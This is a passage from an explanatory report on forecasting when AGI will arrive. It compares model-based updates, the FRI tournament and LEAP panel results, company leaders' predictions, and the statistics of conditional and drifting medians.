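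They reached these dates in several ways, some of which were simple extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The team also kept the old model and all its input ranges but discarded every run in which AI's speed-up did not match 1.7 in November. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because the runs that met both conditions had been accelerating less sharply.

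If the model is right, discarding runs that don't match the evidence is a sound way to update, since it shifts weight to the inputs that predicted what happened. But when the model gave the outcome only a 4% chance, that is also a reason to suspect the model. The surviving runs use unusual inputs, and if something missing from the model caused the acceleration, their dates may be unreliable. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the miss and reached no firm conclusion.

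The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. It comes from taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$), and the same calculation applied to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. Anthropic had the most important data redacted as proprietary, so outsiders can't narrow the range. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees that forecasts should have shifted to earlier dates, but thinks people should have made a large part of that shift months before, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam doubts the trends themselves. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their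 staff use AI, he argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than the extrapolations imply.

Over the whole period, the forecasts moved for quite different reasons.

| Update | New evidence | Changes to the model or its interpretation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Little | New model, with less speed-up from AI before full coding automation | Model's date for full coding automation 3–5 years later |
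| April 2026 | Longer time horizons from new systems | METR's revised measure; lower requirement for the milestone | Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Estimates of uplift and revenue | Two added methods; slower progress after the Automated Coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Simple extrapolations; old model with most runs discarded | Superhuman AI researcher expected in 2027 |

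Evidence about AI was the main reason the predicted dates suggested a speedup in 2026, but not the main reason they suggested a slowdown in late 2025.

### Judgement in the inputs

Critics say the output of such models merely repeats the judgement that went into the inputs while making it look calculated. Much of the record supports them. Davidson set the weights in his central estimate by intuition, and he says he sometimes constrained the inputs using his sense of a reasonable final probability. Kokotajlo's AGI median had been 2027 since December 2022, more than two years before the first *AI 2027* models gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. When he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, he credited one of those models but added that it probably convinced him because "my intuitions have been shaped by events". In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, found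 the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Defenders of these models can reply that judgement is unavoidable and that a model at least lets others dispute it one input at a time. Somebody who distrusts Anthropic's surveys can replace an uplift of 2 with 1.04 and find that the date moves by two years, without rejecting the rest of the model, which they could not do with a bare forecast of "2028". Building a model can also change the forecaster's own estimate. In December 2024, Lifland moved his AGI median three years earlier, partly because an early version of the model gave shorter timelines than he expected. In November 2025, he moved it two years later because the model's successor gave longer ones.

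This reply is strongest for small models. A critic can check each of three inputs and see how it changes the date, but in a model with 33 inputs, the effect of one depends on the values of the others. When the 33-input model failed to predict the speed-up at Anthropic, even its builders could not say which input had been wrong. But they knew within three months that something was wrong, because the model had also given a probability for an event much sooner than AGI.

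## Tournaments and panels that let people judge whether AGI exists, 2022 to 2026

Checking a forecast requires a way to decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus uses tests such as assembling a model car, and Kalshi uses a company's announcement. But a system might pass every test without being generally intelligent, and a company may have commercial reasons to announce AGI. Some organisers therefore name a person or group as judge and ask forecasters to predict what the judge will say. Anyone can check what the judge said, and the judge can consider everything known about AI at the time.

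The Forecasting Research Institute has at least twice relied on people to judge whether AGI exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the judge for its 2022 tournament, and the panellists judge the question in the panel it started in 2025.

### Would Bostrom say that AGI exists?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included specialists in nuclear and biological risks as well as AI. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants went through four stages of deliberation, refining their forecasts and the reasons for them in teams. The institute gave prizes for good written reasoning.

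One question was how likely Bostrom was to affirm that AGI exists by each of three dates. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only about a quarter of the participants answered this question. The 9% for 2030 is the median of five AI experts' answers, so it is the opinion of the one expert in the middle.

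The tournament also had a question about "advanced AI" with conditions much like those of Metaculus' general question, except that the system had to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of assembling a model car. For a system that met all of these, the superforecasters' median year was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The Bostrom question didn't ask for a median year, but we can estimate one by drawing a straight line between the superforecasters' probabilities for 2050 and 2100:

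$$2050 + 50 \times \frac{50 - 20.5}{74.8 - 20.5} \approx 2077.$$

The same calculation gives about 2056 for the experts. Both groups seem to have expected at least ten years between a system passing the tests and Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. They may have thought the tests too easy or expected Bostrom to be slow to commit, but their answers don't show which.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, which it defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13%. A straight line through their earlier answers gives a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by that year. The later survey had a different set of respondents, 78 superforecasters, and Bostrom might not require AI to replace all human labour. Even so, the two figures give very different impressions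 of what superforecasters believed.

Asking direct questions instead of relying on a judge didn't guarantee a clearer view of what people believed, because some answers were inconsistent. In the later survey, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.8% for "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, but only 3% for growth that fast by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. An event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline, so if everyone had answered consistently, neither group's median could have been lower for 2100.

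Four stages of discussion didn't lead everyone to agree. The standard deviation of superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42%, but the spread among the AI experts tripled, though there were only five of them. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which compares a person's forecast with other people's. Participants therefore had reason to consider each other's opinions as well as Bostrom's when they answered the Bostrom question.

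A single judge also has to remain available until the question resolves. Bostrom, born in 1973, would be 127 in 2100, so a question that runs until then needs a rule for replacing him.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of five or six questions. In the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

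Unlike AI Impacts, which surveys a new set of researchers each time, LEAP can follow the same people. Sarma and colleagues think this may help separate real changes of opinion from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence. For example, LEAP asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, increases that new recruits can't have caused.

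People can still drop out, and the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but only 4% between the second and third. The people who agreed to join differed from those the institute invited. About 28% of the experts in the first wave had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave under-represented groups more weight to correct for this, which made little difference to the results of the first three waves.

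Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they perform. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
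- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same results defines AGI more loosely, as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of human performance to beat, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation.

Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, if it happens, rather than the year in which they expected the system to exist. The median expert put the probability of agreement at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

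### Removing the condition

The year 2050 applies only to futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. Many conditional forecasts connect two separate events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses the example of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. LEAP's condition is simpler, because if the panel agrees by 2050 it has necessarily agreed before 2100. If $T$ is the year of agreement, then for any year $t$ before 2100,

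$$P(T \le t) = P(T \le t \mid T < 2100) \times P(T < 2100).$$

A forecaster who held all the median views would therefore multiply each conditional probability by 0.8.

| Agreement by | If it comes before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree this century that AGI exists, which they give an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Linear interpolation between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065 puts that year at about 2057. Saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore puts the median about seven years too early and omits the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. For the superforecasters, multiplying the conditional probability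 by the chance of agreement gives a 40% chance by 2047.

This conversion is approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and the medians together may not match any one expert's views. An example with three imaginary panellists shows how far off it can be.

| Panellist | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
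| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Ana is almost sure that AGI will come this century but expects it late. Chloe thinks it will come soon or not at all. Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three people's own forecasts is 27%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give a result that is too low. The institute has everyone's answers, so it could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median.

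### What "23%" meant

LEAP's first wave had produced results that were harder to interpret. The institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it beats every freelance programmer, writes prize-worthy novels and condenses years of research into days, weeks or months. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow".

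The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the EA Forum, noticed that it had not asked anyone for that chance, and titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

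Let $p$ be a panellist's probability that progress will be rapid. Let $s_R$ be the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid" if it is, and $s_N$ the share if it isn't. The share they should expect overall is

$$p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_N.$$

Very different beliefs can produce the same answer.

| Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
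|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 23% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

The panellist in the top row rules out rapid progress but thinks that nearly a quarter of their colleagues will judge that it happened. The panellist in the middle row expects the panel to be unanimous and right. We can be sure that the predicted share equals the probability only in that case.

Conversely, people who share the same belief can give different answers. titotal imagines someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects about 86% of the panel to recognise it if it comes and about 20% to report it wrongly if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel reporting rapid progress is then 35%, which is the best answer if the institute penalises squared errors, as it does for this kind of question. If it penalised errors in proportion to their size, the best answer would be 20%, the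 share in the more likely case.

Probably few panellists did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute's paper described the question differently in its text and in a footnote, and neither description matched the question panellists were asked. Some panellists may therefore have given their probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, in which case the average of 23% mixes the two.

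The institute corrected its paper and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists "will say" that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also accepted Bouchard's separate criticism that the result should include the words "most closely". Panellists had to choose one of three scenarios, so someone who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario describes would still have had to choose it.

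The institute defended asking forecasters to predict the panel's vote, because that prediction can be scored objectively even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what their colleagues will say. Karger also argued that one flawed question hardly affects a report whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence.

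That last point is fair, and titotal accepts it. But a single answer can't show both what Bob believes about AI and what he believes about the panel. titotal suggests asking separately for the probability of each scenario and for a prediction about the panel, though only the prediction about the panel can be scored. The extra question would make the survey slightly longer, but it would show how much panellists trust the panel as a judge.

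Wave 8's question on AGI is about how likely a majority is, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. The 80% is therefore a probability, but it is the probability of a vote. The institute's heading, "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", doesn't mention the vote.

### Forecasting the judges

The main advantage of a judge is flexibility. Whoever chooses tests in 2020 has to guess which ones will still matter in 2040, and one of Metaculus' questions still requires a Turing test from a contest that has ended. A panel can ignore an outdated test, notice that a system memorised the answers, or consider an ability nobody had thought to test. LEAP's definition also covers every mainly non-physical occupation, which would be very expensive to test directly, so the panel's opinion would have to replace much of that testing.

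The disadvantage is that forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Suppose a system that meets LEAP's definition appears in 2045 and the panel takes five years to be convinced. The correct forecast for the vote would be 2050, which is five years too late as a date for the technology. The panel might also agree too early, if a system impresses it but still fails in a few occupations nobody has checked. Forecasters don't report how much error they expect from the judges, so readers can't correct for it.

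The result of a close vote could also depend on who is on the panel. LEAP's three-year plan ends long before 2050, so the people who vote then may be children now. For the 2030 vote on scenarios, the institute promises a panel of similar composition if the current one is unavailable, and lists that composition as 40% computer scientists, 15% industry, 10% economists and 35% policy specialists. If every computer scientist and industry expert on such a panel thought AGI existed, and none of the others did, the vote would be 55% in favour. Among the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, the same opinions would give only 45%. If the institute weighted the four groups equally, as it does when it reports results, the vote would be exactly 50%, which isn't a majority. Such a clean split is unlikely, since the groups' forecasts have been much alike so far.

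Judging whether AGI exists by "consensus" is even vaguer than judging it by majority. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts how likely it is that scientists will agree by 2040 that AGI has been achieved, but didn't specify how many scientists would have to agree. In its *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 45% of respondents called this somewhat or very likely and 49% called it somewhat or very unlikely. Like LEAP's 23%, these figures are shares of people and don't show what probability anyone gave.

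Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, a small play-money market, leaves the most to its judges, because it doesn't define AGI. The organiser plans to ask voters at the start of each year whether AGI existed in the year before. The market pays out on the first year for which more than half of them say yes. The organiser reasons that people have proposed many criteria and nobody knows which will be generally accepted, so the market should forecast how people will use the word.

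This avoids arguments over wording, but the price depends on who happens to vote and what they mean by AGI at the time. Somebody also has to run the poll, and another user had to step in when the organiser took a break from the site. The prices aren't very informative, since a saved copy of the page shows only five traders. The highest price, 17%, was for 2025, and one user had placed an order to buy at that price.

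The rules can also give AGI a later date than the voters would. This market counts only what voters say about the year that has just ended, whereas Metaculus backdates AGI to when the developers first described the system. If voters first say yes in early 2030 but believe AGI has existed since 2027, the market will still pay out on 2029.

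## Comparing forecasts that use different definitions, percentiles and dates

In late 2026, published dates for human-level AI ranged from "already here" to 2098. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI. The rest arises because forecasters predict different events, quote different percentiles or made their forecasts years apart. Surveys and forecasting platforms usually publish enough detail to tell these causes apart, but people who give dates in interviews rarely do.

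### Dates from leaders and doubts from sceptics

Of the company leaders, Hassabis has described most fully what he is predicting. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In his proposed "Einstein Test", a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In May 2026, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he expected AGI in 2029 or 2030. By October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He gave no probability for either range.

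Altman's statements are harder to compare. In February 2026 he said that AI could reach superintelligence within two years, which NDTV treated as a forecast of AGI by 2028. In July he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In August he said that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year, in a *TIME* interview reported by Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, he called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. In his latest statement, on 1 December, he gave no date for AGI. Rediff's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Will Fuel* (2026) reports his prediction that people's expectations of AI will be completely different by the end of 2027.

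Taken together, these remarks imply that the singularity will arrive before AGI, which few people who use both terms would expect. Altman must have meant different things by the terms on different occasions, so his dates can't be combined into a single forecast. His colleague Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, estimated in August that the company had covered about 80% of the way to AGI, though Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring this. Chen's figure is an estimate of progress and shouldn't be confused with LEAP's 80%, which is the probability that its panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100.

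Amodei has given forecasts for two different events. At Davos in January 2025, he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. At the next Davos meeting, he said AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The second forecast has an earlier date but covers only software engineering, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind about the first.

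Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years", which meant 2025 or 2026. When NDTV quoted this in May 2026, its summary gave his forecast as AGI "possibly within the next two years". Because the summary left out the year of the remark, his deadline appeared to be 2028 instead of 2026.

By the autumn of 2026, some researchers outside the companies were giving forecasts in months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. In October, a former Google DeepMind researcher had put it a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland's worry that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and reports that the alignment researcher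 Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Loss of control and the arrival of superintelligence are different events and may happen at different times. "As soon as next year" also gives only the early end of a forecast's range, so it could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Lifland's group did give a probability, 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028.

Well-known sceptics tend to criticise other people's dates without offering their own. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called the story in *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that larger language models won't lead to human-level AI. Someone could agree with both of them and have a median of 2035 or 2100. Lists of forecasts leave out such views because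 they have no date, which makes opinion look more uniformly early than it is. Sceptics could fix this by giving probabilities, such as "less than 5% by 2030".

### Commercial interest

Company leaders have a financial reason to give early dates, since they raise money on the promise of what their systems will soon do. 80,000 Hours adds that people who lead AI companies are selected for optimism about AI. Leaders can have other motives too. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously.

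A motive is a reason to give someone's date less weight, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. These leaders also see the next generation of systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and guesses that AGI will come later than they say, perhaps by only a few years. Commercial interest can't fully explain early dates, because the AI Futures Project has no AI to sell, wants development to slow down, and still expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. (Its members may be biased for the opposite reason, since early dates strengthen their case for a pause.) Brockman, too, welcomed the "AGI era" four months after OpenAI's contract with Microsoft stopped rewarding the company for reaching AGI, though he was still promoting a new product.

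### Lining up the forecasts

The table shows forecasts that people were still quoting in late 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Statement | Made in | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | HLMI (every task) | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts survey | FAOL (every occupation) | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 | None stated |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 50% by 2050 | April–May 2026 | The panel agrees before 2100 |
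| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including building a model car | 50% by September 2032 | March 2026 | None |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI (top experts matched at virtually all cognitive tasks) | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | None stated |
| Altman | A system at OpenAI that he considers AGI | Before the end of 2026 | August 2026 | None stated |
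| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Within two to three years | January 2025 | None stated |
| Amodei | Most software engineering | Within 6–12 months | January 2026 | None stated |
| Musk | Smarter than the smartest human | "Probably" 2025, or by 2026 | 2024 | None stated |

None of the four company leaders gave a numerical probability, so the years they named could be modes, medians or hopes. One way to compare forecasts that do have probabilities is to pick a single percentile. 80,000 Hours lists the year by which each of five groups gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving: 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, about 2032 for published researchers and 2047 for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. These forecasts share a percentile, but they date from 2022 to January 2025, and the superforecasters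 made theirs before ChatGPT existed. The groups also used different definitions of AGI, and 80,000 Hours marks the company leaders' definition as "unclear".

Two forecasts of different events can still be compared if one event is clearly harder than the other, because a consistent forecaster can't expect the harder one first. HLMI is harder than LEAP's AGI because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's AGI leaves out physical work and can cost five times as much as human labour. HLMI should therefore come later, yet the AI Impacts median for it is 2042, while the LEAP experts' median for AGI is about 2057 once we remove the condition that the panel agrees this century. LEAP's system also has to be on sale, and its date is that of the panel's vote, but if HLMI arrived in 2042, those two steps would have to take 15 years to explain the gap. The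 two groups probably do disagree, although the HLMI question's assumption of no major disruption could account for part of the difference.

The AI Futures Project and LEAP are further apart. TED-AI is the higher bar, because it has to match top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI at least a 35% chance before 2028, and LEAP's experts give only about a 20% chance that their panel will agree by 2039 that AGI has arrived. The Project's assumption of no deliberate slowdown explains little of this gap. Even if a slowdown had a 43% chance of happening and was certain to delay TED-AI past 2027, the 35% would fall only to 20%, which is about LEAP's figure but for a date more than ten years earlier. However, LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so they might give much earlier dates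 now.

The same method doesn't work for Hassabis and Metaculus. A system could derive general relativity and be unable to build a model car, or the reverse. Neither task is clearly harder, so the gap between 2028–2029 and 2032 doesn't show who is more optimistic about AI.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement over AGI. They find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Summaries can also change the event being forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts asked only when machines could do the work. A reader who relied on their description would take 2098 as a forecast of adoption rather than capability.

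### "AGI 2027"

On 8 October 2026 Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, published the ninth annual State of AI Report, which he announced in *The State of AI Report 2026*. The last of its nine predictions for the following 12 months is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in a Korean article, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), that the prediction comes without a definition of AGI.

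The omission is surprising because Benaich's team grades its predictions in public. The State of AI Report scorecard covers 59 forecasts since 2018 and counts 53% of them as hits. According to Lee, the team thinks a prediction with several conditions should have to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. Its deadline is also unclear, since it could be October 2027, 12 months after publication, or the end of that year.

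Readers therefore have to supply their own definition. The Hong Kong news site etnet, in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, said the report predicted AI that surpasses humans across a broad range of intelligence. Under other definitions, the prediction ranges from out of date to very unlikely. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, Huang had said as early as March 2026 that AGI was here, so by his usage "AGI 2027" was already out of date when Benaich published it. The AI Futures Project gives the prediction a 35–65% chance if AGI means TED-AI, and LEAP's experts give it a far lower chance if AGI means whatever their panel would accept.

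A written definition of AGI doesn't help much if nobody applies it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brockman said that Astra might be AGI, but OpenAI didn't formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The model scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Tech Trenches notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a different test for AGI, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit.

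A small survey in the same month shows how a loose definition can lead to earlier forecasts. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Two-thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would arrive by 2031, 11 years before the AI Impacts median for HLMI.

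"A wide range" of tasks is a much lower bar than "every task", and each respondent had to decide how wide the range should be. Two researchers could therefore agree about what current systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Some answers are also hard to reconcile, since 22.3% said AGI was already here but only 19.4% said current methods are enough to reach it. At least three people therefore said that AGI exists but did not say that current methods can produce it. The survey had only 103 respondents, 44% of them in Europe, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it does show that some agree with Huang and Brockman.

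### When the date moves and the belief doesn't

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't arrived yet. The chance of getting through $m$ years without it is $0.93^m$. The median wait is the $m$ at which this equals one half:

$$m = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.93} \approx 9.6 \text{ years}.$$

At the end of 2026 the forecaster's median is therefore in 2036. As with the exponential distribution earlier, the years already spent waiting don't change the expected remaining wait. After five years without AGI, the median wait is still 9.6 years, so the median year is 2041. A journalist could report that the forecaster had pushed AGI back by five years, although the forecaster had not changed their mind. In 2026 they would have given a 70% chance that AGI would not arrive in the next five years, since $0.93^5 \approx 0.70$.

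How much later a predicted date should become after each year without human-level AI depends on the forecaster's beliefs. With the lognormal curve used earlier, five such years move the median only three years later. A forecaster who thinks the yearly chance is constant but doesn't know its size should move the date further, because each year without success suggests that the chance is small. Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/11 gives a median wait of $10 + n$ years after $n$ years without success. Each additional year without success therefore makes the remaining wait one year longer and the predicted date two years later.

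| Belief at the end of 2026 | Median year | Median year at the end of 2031, if there is still no AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal wait with a median of 14 years | 2040 | 2043 |
| Constant chance of 7% a year | 2036 | 2041 |
| Constant chance of unknown size | 2036 | 2046 |

According to an old joke, AGI is always 20 years away. The forecaster from 1960 who gave AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year could keep saying this forever, because that rate always gives an even chance of arrival within the next 20 years. But in 1960 they gave only a one in eight chance to there being no AGI by 2020, since that would take three such 20-year waits. After those three waits, most people would suspect that 3.4% was too high and lengthen their forecast to 30 or 40 years.

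The surveys don't fit the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Michie's respondents gave a median of 50 years in 1972. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. If the wait had stayed at 45 years, the 2024 survey would have given a date of 2069, not 2042. Expressed as a constant yearly chance of HLMI arriving, the median forecast rose from 1.5% in 2016 to 3.8% in 2024. The joke is closer to the truth for the published predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied, since about a third of them put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, but different people made those predictions at different times.

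### The same forecasters from 2023 to 2026

Like LEAP, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows the same forecasters over time. They are 13 people, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Hassabis and Cotra, as well as Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. All are forecasting when machines will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It shows their median dates as they stood in about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026.

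From 2023 to early 2025, most of the dates moved earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' review of AGI forecasts, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The tracker's author links the first shift to ChatGPT, the second to the prominence of xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, and the third to rapid progress at Anthropic.

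Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, gives another reason why forecasts made in 2025 gave later dates. In Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, he says that people had realised how uneven AI's performance is. He adds that real-world inertia will delay complete social change. That inertia is a reason to forecast later dates for AI's effects, but not for its abilities.

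Passing time can't account for all of the shift. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved more than two years later between April and December 2025, while even the forecaster who assumes a constant but unknown chance would have moved by less than a year and a half. The new model accounted for most of the rest of the AI Futures Project's shift. In 2026, forecasts moved to earlier dates, which passing time can't explain because an uneventful year can only move a median later.

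The tracker's author admits that its shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people, and Metaculus' question requires a robot that can build a model car. The tracker also includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts, which leaves out Marcus and many others who doubt that AGI is near.

FutureSearch suggests that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change, because they should already have moved that way. This isn't quite right. The forecaster with a constant 7% chance is 93% sure that their date will be later in a year's time. What they can't predict is the average change. Their mean wait is $1/0.07$, or 14.3 years. If the year passes without AGI, their expected arrival moves to 15.3 years from the starting date, and if AGI comes within the year, it drops to 1:

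$$0.93 \times 15.3 + 0.07 \times 1 \approx 14.3.$$

We should therefore expect a sound forecaster to keep moving the predicted date slightly later until AGI arrives. A long run of moves to earlier dates is more suspicious, since it suggests that the forecaster keeps reacting too little to the evidence.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates kept moving earlier after April, slightly in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and sharply in November. But Lifland's November median for the superhuman AI researcher can't be added directly to the tracker as its next point, because an AI that can replace a company's researchers may not be able to do most other cognitive work.

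## Scoring a forecast whose event may be decades away

Comparing forecasts shows who expects human-level AI sooner, but not who forecasts better. To find that out, someone has to score the forecasts against what happens, using a rule that gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs.

### Rules that reward honesty

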